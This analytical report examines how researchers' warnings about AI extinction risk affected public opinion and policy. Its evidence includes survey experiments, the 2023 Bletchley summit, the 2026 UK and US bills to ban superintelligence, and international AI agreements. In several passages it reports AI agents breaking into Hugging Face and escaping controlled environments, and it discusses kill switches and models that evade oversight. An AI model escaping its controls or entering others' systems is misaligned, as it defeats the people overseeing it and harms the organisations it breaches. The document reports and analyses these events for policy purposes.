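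Existential Risk Observatory also found that, on average, 40% of participants mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher after seeing the material. This figure probably overstates the effect. It counted every move up as a success and grouped moves down with no change, so even if people's answers had only varied at random, some would have counted as successes. The rise in the average estimate does not have this flaw. But participants could easily guess what the survey was about, and there was no comparison group that watched something unrelated. Two of the videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom is an AI researcher, so their effect may have come more from fame than from expertise.

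Attendees at the Harvard book event in March 2026 spent much more time with the arguments. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. After a final round of audience questions, attendees repeated the anonymous survey they had taken before the talk. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose from seven wide ranges, and the median rose by 20 points because it moved into the next range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% did not change their answer.

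Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who already knew a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to show that experts found the case unconvincing.

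The study had no control group, so Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or from a wish to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to come, so the results may not apply to people who would never attend such a talk. The finding about newcomers is plausible, because people who have already heard the arguments have less to learn from them. But attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and some who found the talk surprising may have decided that they had known less than they thought.

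### Who gives the warning

The effect of the letters and resignations depends largely on whether it matters to people that a warning comes from an AI researcher. No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning of extinction when it comes from a scientist, an executive or a politician.

The closest design is a Chinese experiment from April 2026, described in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026). In it, 635 adults viewed a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo, then rated the post's credibility and their own fear. The post was attributed to one of six sources, which included scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. Zhang has released the data and a description of the design, but no findings. Each source had only about 106 readers, enough to detect a large difference in credibility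 but probably not a small one. In another online experiment, on AI's environmental effects, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

American focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that the messenger matters more to some audiences than to others. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which participants signalled their reactions while hearing arguments for AI safeguards. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which was much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

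This fits the view that incidents persuade people who are unmoved by warnings, but the comparison was not randomised. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. The July script also relied on executives, whom conservatives may distrust for reasons that don't apply to a professor.

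Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2025 that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, although views of AI science were less politicised. AI researchers who warn the public therefore cannot assume they will benefit from the general prestige of science.

Readers of an open letter with hundreds of signatures also learn that many experts agree. The best evidence on the effect of such messages comes from research on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 participants on the effect of telling people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected misperceptions about scientists' views by almost half a standard deviation, a substantial effect, but only slightly increased belief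 in climate change itself.

The nearest equivalent for AI concerned its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support. AI researchers disagree about the chance of extinction, but a message could accurately say that most of them take catastrophic risks seriously. No published experiment seems to have tested such a message, or a warning from Geoffrey Hinton followed by Yann LeCun's reply, which is closer to what newspaper readers see.

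### How large the effects are and how long they last

The studies that measured belief in existential danger found average changes of similar size, even though the material ranged from a few headlines to an hour's discussion.

| Study | Material | Compared with | Average change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | Five headlines with opening texts | Random control group | 0.28 on 1 to 5 | 7% |
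| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five headlines with opening texts | Random control group | 0.25 on 1 to 5 | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five headlines with opening texts | Random control group | 0.31 on 1 to 10 | 3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Article or video | Same people before | 6.8 points on 0 to 100% | 7% |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk, discussion and questions | Same people before | 6 points on 0 to 100% | 6% |

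Some of the similarity is a coincidence, because a step on a five-point scale and a percentage estimate measure different things. But a single warning clearly does not turn a typical sceptic into a believer. Effects of this size would also be hard to see in national polls. If a third of adults read a warning and the share of them who are concerned rose by six points, the national figure would rise by two points. A pollster would need about 4,700 respondents in each of two polls just to reduce the margin of error on that change to two points. Polls could therefore stay flat even if warnings have a small effect on the people who notice them.

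None of these studies followed participants for weeks. Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist, which would leave its participants' average estimate 3 or 4 points higher than at the start. Nobody has checked this for warnings about AI. An experimenter could check by questioning the treated and control groups again a month later, provided that similar numbers dropped out of each. Outside experiments, people may also hear new warnings before the effect of the last one has faded, along with replies from critics.

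Internet searches suggest that attention, at least, fades quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, and that the Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them. They also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They caution that search data are volatile. People can also be worried without searching for anything.

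Turning worry into political action is harder still. Menon and Zhang's participants became more concerned about unemployment without wanting different policies. Johanna's participants said they were somewhat more likely to read or talk about AI risks in the following six months, but the effects were small and nobody checked whether they did. Hoes and Gilardi's measures included a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to real behaviour, but signing a petition during a survey takes a few seconds, and their article concentrates on people's ratings of risks. A better test would count how many participants later wrote to a legislator or went to a meeting.

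People may also support rules without believing in catastrophe. Engagious found that participants backed six measures, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men still supported a binding international agreement. If such views are common, campaigners could win support for many safeguards by talking about jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. But the researchers acknowledge that such a campaign could stall at measures like parental controls, which would reassure many families but would not stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

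## What political records show about the influence of warnings

Speeches, bills, invitations and dates are more direct evidence of political influence than polls are. These records suggest that in 2023 researchers' warnings helped turn a British summit on AI into one on AI's most extreme dangers. In 2026, politicians cited the July incident at least as often as any warning, and rivalry with China and the desire for investment shaped much of what they did.

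### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the pause letter, but if the letter mattered, it should have left traces, such as a minister who quoted it or a policy that changed after it appeared.

Political scientists, following Stephen Van Evera, sort such evidence by what it can prove. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive. For example, the claim that a letter led a government to hold a summit fails if the government made its decision before the letter came out. Passing proves little, because many other things also happened before the decision. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing one does not refute it. A memo in which a minister says she is calling a summit because of the letter would almost prove the claim, but ministers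 rarely write such things down, so the lack of a memo would not disprove it.

Most evidence is not conclusive, and its strength depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a letter did or did not influence a prime minister, who then quotes it in a speech. Suppose also that a prime minister would quote 60% of the letters that influenced him and 20% of those that did not, the latter because speechwriters like famous names. The quotation is then three times as likely if the letter influenced him, so the odds that it did rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a quotation is decent evidence of influence, though far from proof.

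Judging a warning's influence in each episode means asking whether officials cited it, whether the timing fits, whether they met the people who gave it, and whether they would have acted anyway. The last question is the hardest to answer, and the best clues are what the government was already doing and what other governments did after hearing the same warning.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

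On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became news, the British government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and proposed no new regulator. On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Ministers wanted the taskforce to build British capability as well as make the technology safe. ChatGPT could explain this much government interest even without the letter.

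A US Senate judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman on 16 May, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter. Senators asked the witnesses about the letter's proposed six-month moratorium, so they knew about the letter. Altman replied that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, and suggested that a government agency should license the most capable models. The extinction statement could not have influenced this hearing, because it came out two weeks later. Bengio and Russell testified on 25 July, with Dario Amodei, and in September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline of a licensing law, which Congress never passed. Altman, a prominent executive, had also backed licensing, so the proposal is poor evidence that the researchers' letters persuaded anyone.

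On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement, which all three company heads signed, appeared six days later. It therefore cannot have introduced Sunak to the idea, though its signatories may have done so in person. Sunak responded on Twitter that the government was "looking very carefully" at the statement and that he would raise the subject on his upcoming US visit. On 7 June, at the start of that visit, his government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The announcement mentioned the meeting with the company heads and recent talks in the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

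Eight days is very little time to think of a summit and get it approved, so officials had probably been discussing one already. The warnings seem to have had more effect on the summit's subject than on the decision to hold it. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he explained that people might lose control of AI, although he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. Politico had reported in September that people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, had gained influence over his AI policy. The appointment of Ian Hogarth is a better sign of the warnings' influence, because putting someone who had just issued a warning in charge of a £100 million programme is a bigger commitment than quoting one. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times in April against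 the race to "God-like AI", and Sunak's government made him chair of the taskforce in June.

Sunak also wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, and the G7 had begun its own talks on AI in Hiroshima in May. He might well have held some kind of AI summit even if nobody had published a letter. But the G7 talks covered copyright, disinformation and much else. Britain probably would not have called a summit mainly on the dangers of frontier models if leading researchers and company heads had not spent the spring talking about them.

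### Westminster before and after the July incident

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute. British politicians kept discussing catastrophic risks after Sunak lost office.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | MPs debate AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber |
| 8 January 2026 | A peer asks the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain |
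| 3 February 2026 | Peers question a minister on AI risks on the day the second International AI Safety Report comes out |
| 16 July 2026 | Peers ask about AI legislation on the day Hugging Face announces that it has been hacked |
| 8 September 2026 | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 11 September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill |
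| 30 November 2026 | Burnham tells a committee of MPs that AI is at a "tipping point" |

These occasions are only a selection, so they cannot show how much parliamentary attention grew. A proper count would search the official record each month for a fixed set of terms, such as "superintelligence" and "loss of control", and divide the number of matches by the total number of speeches. The dates still show that Parliament was discussing the subject before the July incident. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced another debate in November, led by an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. It was the "first" only if one excludes debates in Westminster Hall or sharply distinguishes AI safety from the regulation of advanced AI.

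The MP who opened the December 2025 debate thanked two members of PauseAI, a protest group, for help preparing for it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the January debate, the peer asked for public recognition that superintelligence could cause extinction, a ban on developing it in Britain, and British leadership towards an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The last two are the core of the bill that Sobel introduced eight months later.

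The government was less interested. In February a minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that Britain was "championing international safety standards", according to Parallel Parliament. In July, when peers asked about AI legislation, the government pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The previous Labour government, under Keir Starmer, had promised a comprehensive AI law that never appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency. Sobel had proposed one in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with support from more than ten MPs from several parties, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

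### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Sobel in Britain, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States, introduced bills that would ban superintelligence outright.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
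| Main provision | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has safety rules and a review process | Ban on developing, deploying or operating such systems, with monitoring of computing power and other "precursors" |
| Heaviest penalties | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Life in prison; a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
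| Abroad | Policy of seeking a worldwide ban | Duty to seek a worldwide ban |
| Status | In committee in both chambers | Introduced on 8 September; second reading scheduled for 13 November; no government support |

The American definition depends partly on how intelligent a system is, so it could cover an AI that is brilliant at medical research but has no means of harming anyone. The sponsors' own descriptions also leave its exact scope unclear. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their press release, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary with a threshold that developers could reach much sooner, since a system need only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it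 does.

The British definition is based on what a system could do to the state, not on how intelligent it is. This is closer to what the people giving the warnings fear, but harder to test before a system does damage. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would therefore also regulate precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, and developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to hack, manipulate people or acquire money independently. Automating AI research would be an offence with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence. That provision would matter first, because the leading companies already believe they may be close to automating their research.

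According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the American bill would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The number is not far below outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, which was the threshold in the 2023 pause letter. Three and a half years later, a pause at that level would cover many more models. Landes lists the bills as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Trump could veto a bill.

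The British bill has poor prospects too. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Such bills rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Five days after the date set for the bill's second reading, Davies described Lake's debate as the first on its subject, so MPs had probably not debated the bill by then.

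### Who gave the politicians the idea

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*. The two bills are therefore not independent evidence that warnings had persuaded politicians in both countries. Stuart Russell spoke to a small audience in Westminster, including some MPs, the day before Sobel introduced his bill. He said there was a high chance of a "Chernobyl-sized disaster", which he called the better of the two realistic outcomes if governments did not regulate AI. Sobel's bill was already written by then, so Russell's talk may have won it supporters but did not inspire it.

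ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Jacob Coxon's warning had woken lawmakers "the world over". The dates contradict the strongest version of this claim. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced his bill on 3 September, while the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he unveiled it on 23 September. He most likely announced his plan on the earlier date and introduced the text on the later one. Either way, he had decided on a ban before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have helped to win support for both bills afterwards. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the 70 or more parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham on 11 September included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Sobel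 wrote in PoliticsHome that over 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is a wider demand than a ban, so the number does not measure support for his bill.

The sponsors cited both warnings and incidents. Sanders said in the press release that "scientists have been clear" about the threat to humanity, and Casar referred to experts' warnings. According to MeriTalk, Sanders' office said the bill was necessary because AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the British bill followed a series of such incidents.

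The American political scientist John Kingdon observed that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem that it fits. This describes the British case well. The demand for a ban was on record in the Lords six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Campaigners and researchers supplied the proposal, and the incident gave MPs a reason to listen to it. Mynet reported that the incident was especially important in making lawmakers aware of the risks.

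### Washington

Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress privately in mid-September. When they asked how long they had to put safeguards in place, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit (2026). He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". Even Hinton, the most famous of the researchers, relied on the Hugging Face breach to make his case, calling it a "little Chernobyl".

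The House then left for the election campaign, and regulation in the Senate remained stalled. Some of the activity was bipartisan, however. In July, Republicans and Democrats had sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments. It also mentioned a June executive order that created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Trump signed the order a month before the July incident, so at least this safety measure could not have been prompted by the incident or the warnings that followed.

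Trump's own remarks do not form a simple story of denial followed by conversion.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Warned against slowing AI down, but was not against some guardrails |
| 14 September | The only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president; warnings are "hoaxes" |
| 22 September | "We will only encourage superintelligence" |
| 1 October | The Justice Department and the FBI are the guardrail |
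| November | "I don't mind guardrails" |

Trump repeated the hoax accusation in a phone call to Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who might include China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three rebuffs to calls for safety rules in three days. At the UN, Trump promised to encourage superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported, but he was using the word for AI in general.

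The timing of Trump's remarks does not settle whether the warnings influenced him. In November he told CBS' *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails". He had met Amodei for dinner, and said afterwards that their views were only "a little bit different", according to *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (News, 2026). But *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he had said nearly the same thing in September, and the most obvious change since then was that his party had lost the midterm elections. In the interview he said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* (The Indian Express) reported that he also did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

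Trump told CBS that the dangers of AI were manageable and that falling behind China was unacceptable. His argument about China is the most serious objection to acting on the warnings, and someone can make it without believing that AI is safe. Roussel and colleagues modelled a contest in which two states can either race to build superintelligence or pause. Racing gives each a chance of supremacy but carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe for both. When the states are almost level and each fears the other's victory more than a loss of control, both race, even if they expect it to end badly. If they fear a loss of control more, a joint pause can become stable, though each may still need assurance that the other has stopped. In this model, a warning can change a government's policy only by raising its estimate of the damage from losing control relative to the damage from losing the race.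 A government with Trump's stated beliefs would race.

### Brussels and Dublin

European leaders were more receptive, but they mostly talked about other subjects. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI laboratories to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The Straits Times. Amodei had published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days earlier, and company staff had used almost the same phrase as the title of their July statement. The shared wording is about the strongest evidence of influence in the public record of 2026, and it shows that the industry's warning had reached her. She responded by offering to help companies with their own plan. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, considered the EU's existing law, the AI Act, sufficient.

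On the same day as the Commission's offer, Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop trustworthy AI. Governments do not usually agree on a joint grant of that size in a few days, so Bengio's longer record of research and warnings explains the grant better than that week's news does.

António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, invited them to discuss AI in Dublin on 13 November. In the passages of his letter quoted by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, he recalled that the leaders had stressed investment in new technology in March, and said that the rapid development of AI called for a first proper discussion of its opportunities and its effects on society. The discussion thus grew out of economic policy talks that predated the July incident. Costa gave the first session, on competitiveness and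 "sovereignty" (less dependence on foreign suppliers), to Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Hinton's session covered fundamental rights, child protection, democracy, market concentration and security. Von der Leyen said on arrival that leaders would also discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*.

Hinton had said beforehand that he would tell the leaders about a forecast that frightened him. Paul Christiano, whom he had just heard lecture in Toronto, thought AI might outsmart people within 18 months. "And we'll see how they react," Hinton added, according to a repost on Freedom Bunker (2026). He has also argued that developers should have to show an independent body that advanced models are safe before releasing them, as drug companies do, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026).

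The leaders' public reaction was mainly about catching up. Von der Leyen called for faster adoption of AI and said technological sovereignty would require "at least" €500 billion in investment, while Emmanuel Macron said there was "no time to lose", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported that the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven large computing centres. On safety, Costa said the EU's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards, and named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to do so, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The leaders did not announce anything like the approval process that Hinton wants. They will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen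 in Belgium, and a social summit later that year will focus on AI's effects on work.

The invitation to Hinton easily passes the contact test, but the Dublin meeting is modest evidence that the warnings had influence. Costa would probably have held a meeting on AI and competitiveness without them, but they are a likely reason why half of it was about risk and why he chose Hinton to speak. The evidence will be stronger if the leaders agree in February on a safety measure that was not on the agenda before November.

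### Burnham's change of position

In September Burnham's government declined to support Sobel's bill. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction. He announced an AI cabinet committee that he will chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

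Unusually, the prime minister explained where his concern came from. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and the AI Security Institute had briefed him in a letter that he asked it to publish. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The institute grew out of the taskforce that Hogarth chaired in 2023. The warnings of that year may therefore have had their greatest political effect by helping to create a body of government scientists who could privately warn a later prime minister.

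Recent cyberattacks offer a strong rival explanation. Just before Burnham spoke, an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not established who was responsible. The National Cyber Security Centre had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These events explain his review of government cyber defences and his plans for the cybersecurity bill better than any essay does. They do not explain why he spoke about AI that builds itself, which was unrelated to the attack but central to what the institute and the company heads had been saying.

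The September letter from MPs and peers asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. He is now seeking one, but it is a compact on human control and transparency, without the ban they wanted. The G20 was an obvious forum for any British initiative in 2027, so his use of it is only slight evidence that they influenced him.

### How much was due to the warnings

Governments in Washington, Brussels and London heard much the same warnings and knew about the same incidents, but responded very differently. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. The warnings and incidents cannot explain such differences. Trump's rivalry with China, the EU's dependence on foreign technology and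 Britain's investment in its own experts explain them better.

The warnings had the most influence on which danger politicians discussed and whom they invited to discuss it. Without them, a breach by automated agents might have looked like an ordinary cybersecurity failure, as it still does to some critics. Incidents had more influence than warnings on when politicians acted and how many joined in, especially across party lines. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote to Burnham and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that governments must step in on superintelligence whether or not the insiders' warnings were genuine.

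Requests from industry are hard to separate from researchers' warnings, because Amodei and Hassabis are both researchers and company heads. Von der Leyen adopted the companies' phrase and Burnham phoned their leaders, while only backbenchers and a Senate minority took up the academics' demand for a ban. Politicians may have found the companies' requests easier to accept because they required less.

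Some pressure on the AI industry had little to do with researchers or rogue agents. Landes reported that American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres in November and passed about 33 that restricted them, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

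## What governments have agreed in writing

Since 2019 governments have adopted more than a dozen international texts on AI. Only one is a treaty, and in late October 2026 it still needed four more ratifications to enter into force. Governments named catastrophic harm or loss of control mostly in texts from 2023 and 2024, soon after the first cluster of warnings. Neither is prominent in later texts with wider support, and G20 ministers mentioned neither in the principles they endorsed seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

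| Text | Adopters | Notable absentees | Legal force | What adopters took on | Catastrophic risk or loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | 47 at the revision, including the EU | China, India, Russia | Soft law | Promote five principles, follow five policy recommendations | Only a means to override or shut down misbehaving systems |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | 193 member states | United States and Israel, then outside UNESCO | Soft law | Report on progress every four years | No |
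| G7 Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | China, India | Voluntary, for developers | Encourage developers to follow eleven actions | Self-replicating models; biological, chemical and nuclear risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia | Soft law | Build shared evidence and national policies | Both |
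| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Soft law | Cooperate on safety science | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Soft law | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Systems that evade human oversight |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | None | Recommendations | Cooperate, help developing countries build capacity | No |
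| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members, without a vote | None | Soft law | Set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue | No |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | China, India, Russia, Brazil | Treaty, not in force | Protect human rights, assess risks, provide remedies | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | Soft law | Nothing specific | No |
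| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | No leading AI power | Soft law | Voluntary cooperation under seven headings | Not in the headings |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 ministers | South Africa, probably | Soft law | "Aim to" rely on existing rules first | No |

### Principles from before the warnings

Governments had endorsed safe AI years before the pause letter. In May 2019 the members of the OECD and a few other countries adopted five principles, one of which is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. A month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them, which brought in China, India and Russia. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but binding rules can use its wording. EU legislators and the drafters of the Council of Europe convention based their legal definitions of an AI system on the OECD's.

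When OECD ministers revised the principles in May 2024, they added that, where appropriate, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This mild response to the fear of losing control came after the warnings of 2023. It is fairly concrete, since an auditor can check whether a company can shut its system down.

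The plainest prohibitions in any of the global texts date from November 2021, when the members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. They also agreed that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI. China joined the consensus but kept operating one of the world's largest surveillance systems. UNESCO could do little about that because it can only ask its members to report on their progress.

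### Catastrophic risk in the texts of 2023 and 2024

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders endorsed eleven principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under these, developers should look for risks such as models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, copy themselves, or train other models. The code is voluntary, and the G7 governments did not promise to enforce it.

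Two days later, ministers and officials at Bletchley Park described the danger in stronger terms. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It lists misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible sources of risk. The United States and China both agreed to this wording, five months after the extinction statement, and no other text they have both endorsed comes closer to what the researchers were warning about.

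The promises are much weaker than the description of the danger. Governments resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, support a research network and develop their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate". They said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. A government could keep these promises by funding some research, without passing any law.

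The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more ambitious plan. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or replicating itself without permission. They set out to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. Companies made a similar promise about their own models. Such thresholds would be a large step towards red lines, because an inspector could check a model against them. But China attended the summit without signing the ministerial statement, and the Paris statement nine months later set no thresholds.

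The larger Seoul text is therefore more specific than Bletchley's about what might go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of an international norm. An American company cannot count on its Chinese rivals to stop at a threshold that China has not accepted.

### What changed in Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit of February 2025, which the French hosts called an "action" summit, participants instead gave priority to access to AI, jobs, the environment and competition. In their statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they stressed "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem" and singled out open AI models. The word "safe" still appeared in a list of adjectives that also included "human-centric" and "ethical". Participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not repeat the word "catastrophic".

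ThePrint counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union among the signatories. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives the number of countries as 61, perhaps because some joined later. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

A British government spokesperson said Britain had not signed the statement because it offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Britain was not boycotting the summit, since it had signed other Paris texts on sustainability and cybersecurity. A few days later, it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute, which is consistent with the stated concern about national security. Downing Street denied that it had simply followed Washington. The denial is hard to test, because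 a government that wanted to please Donald Trump three weeks into his second term would also have had reason to hide it.

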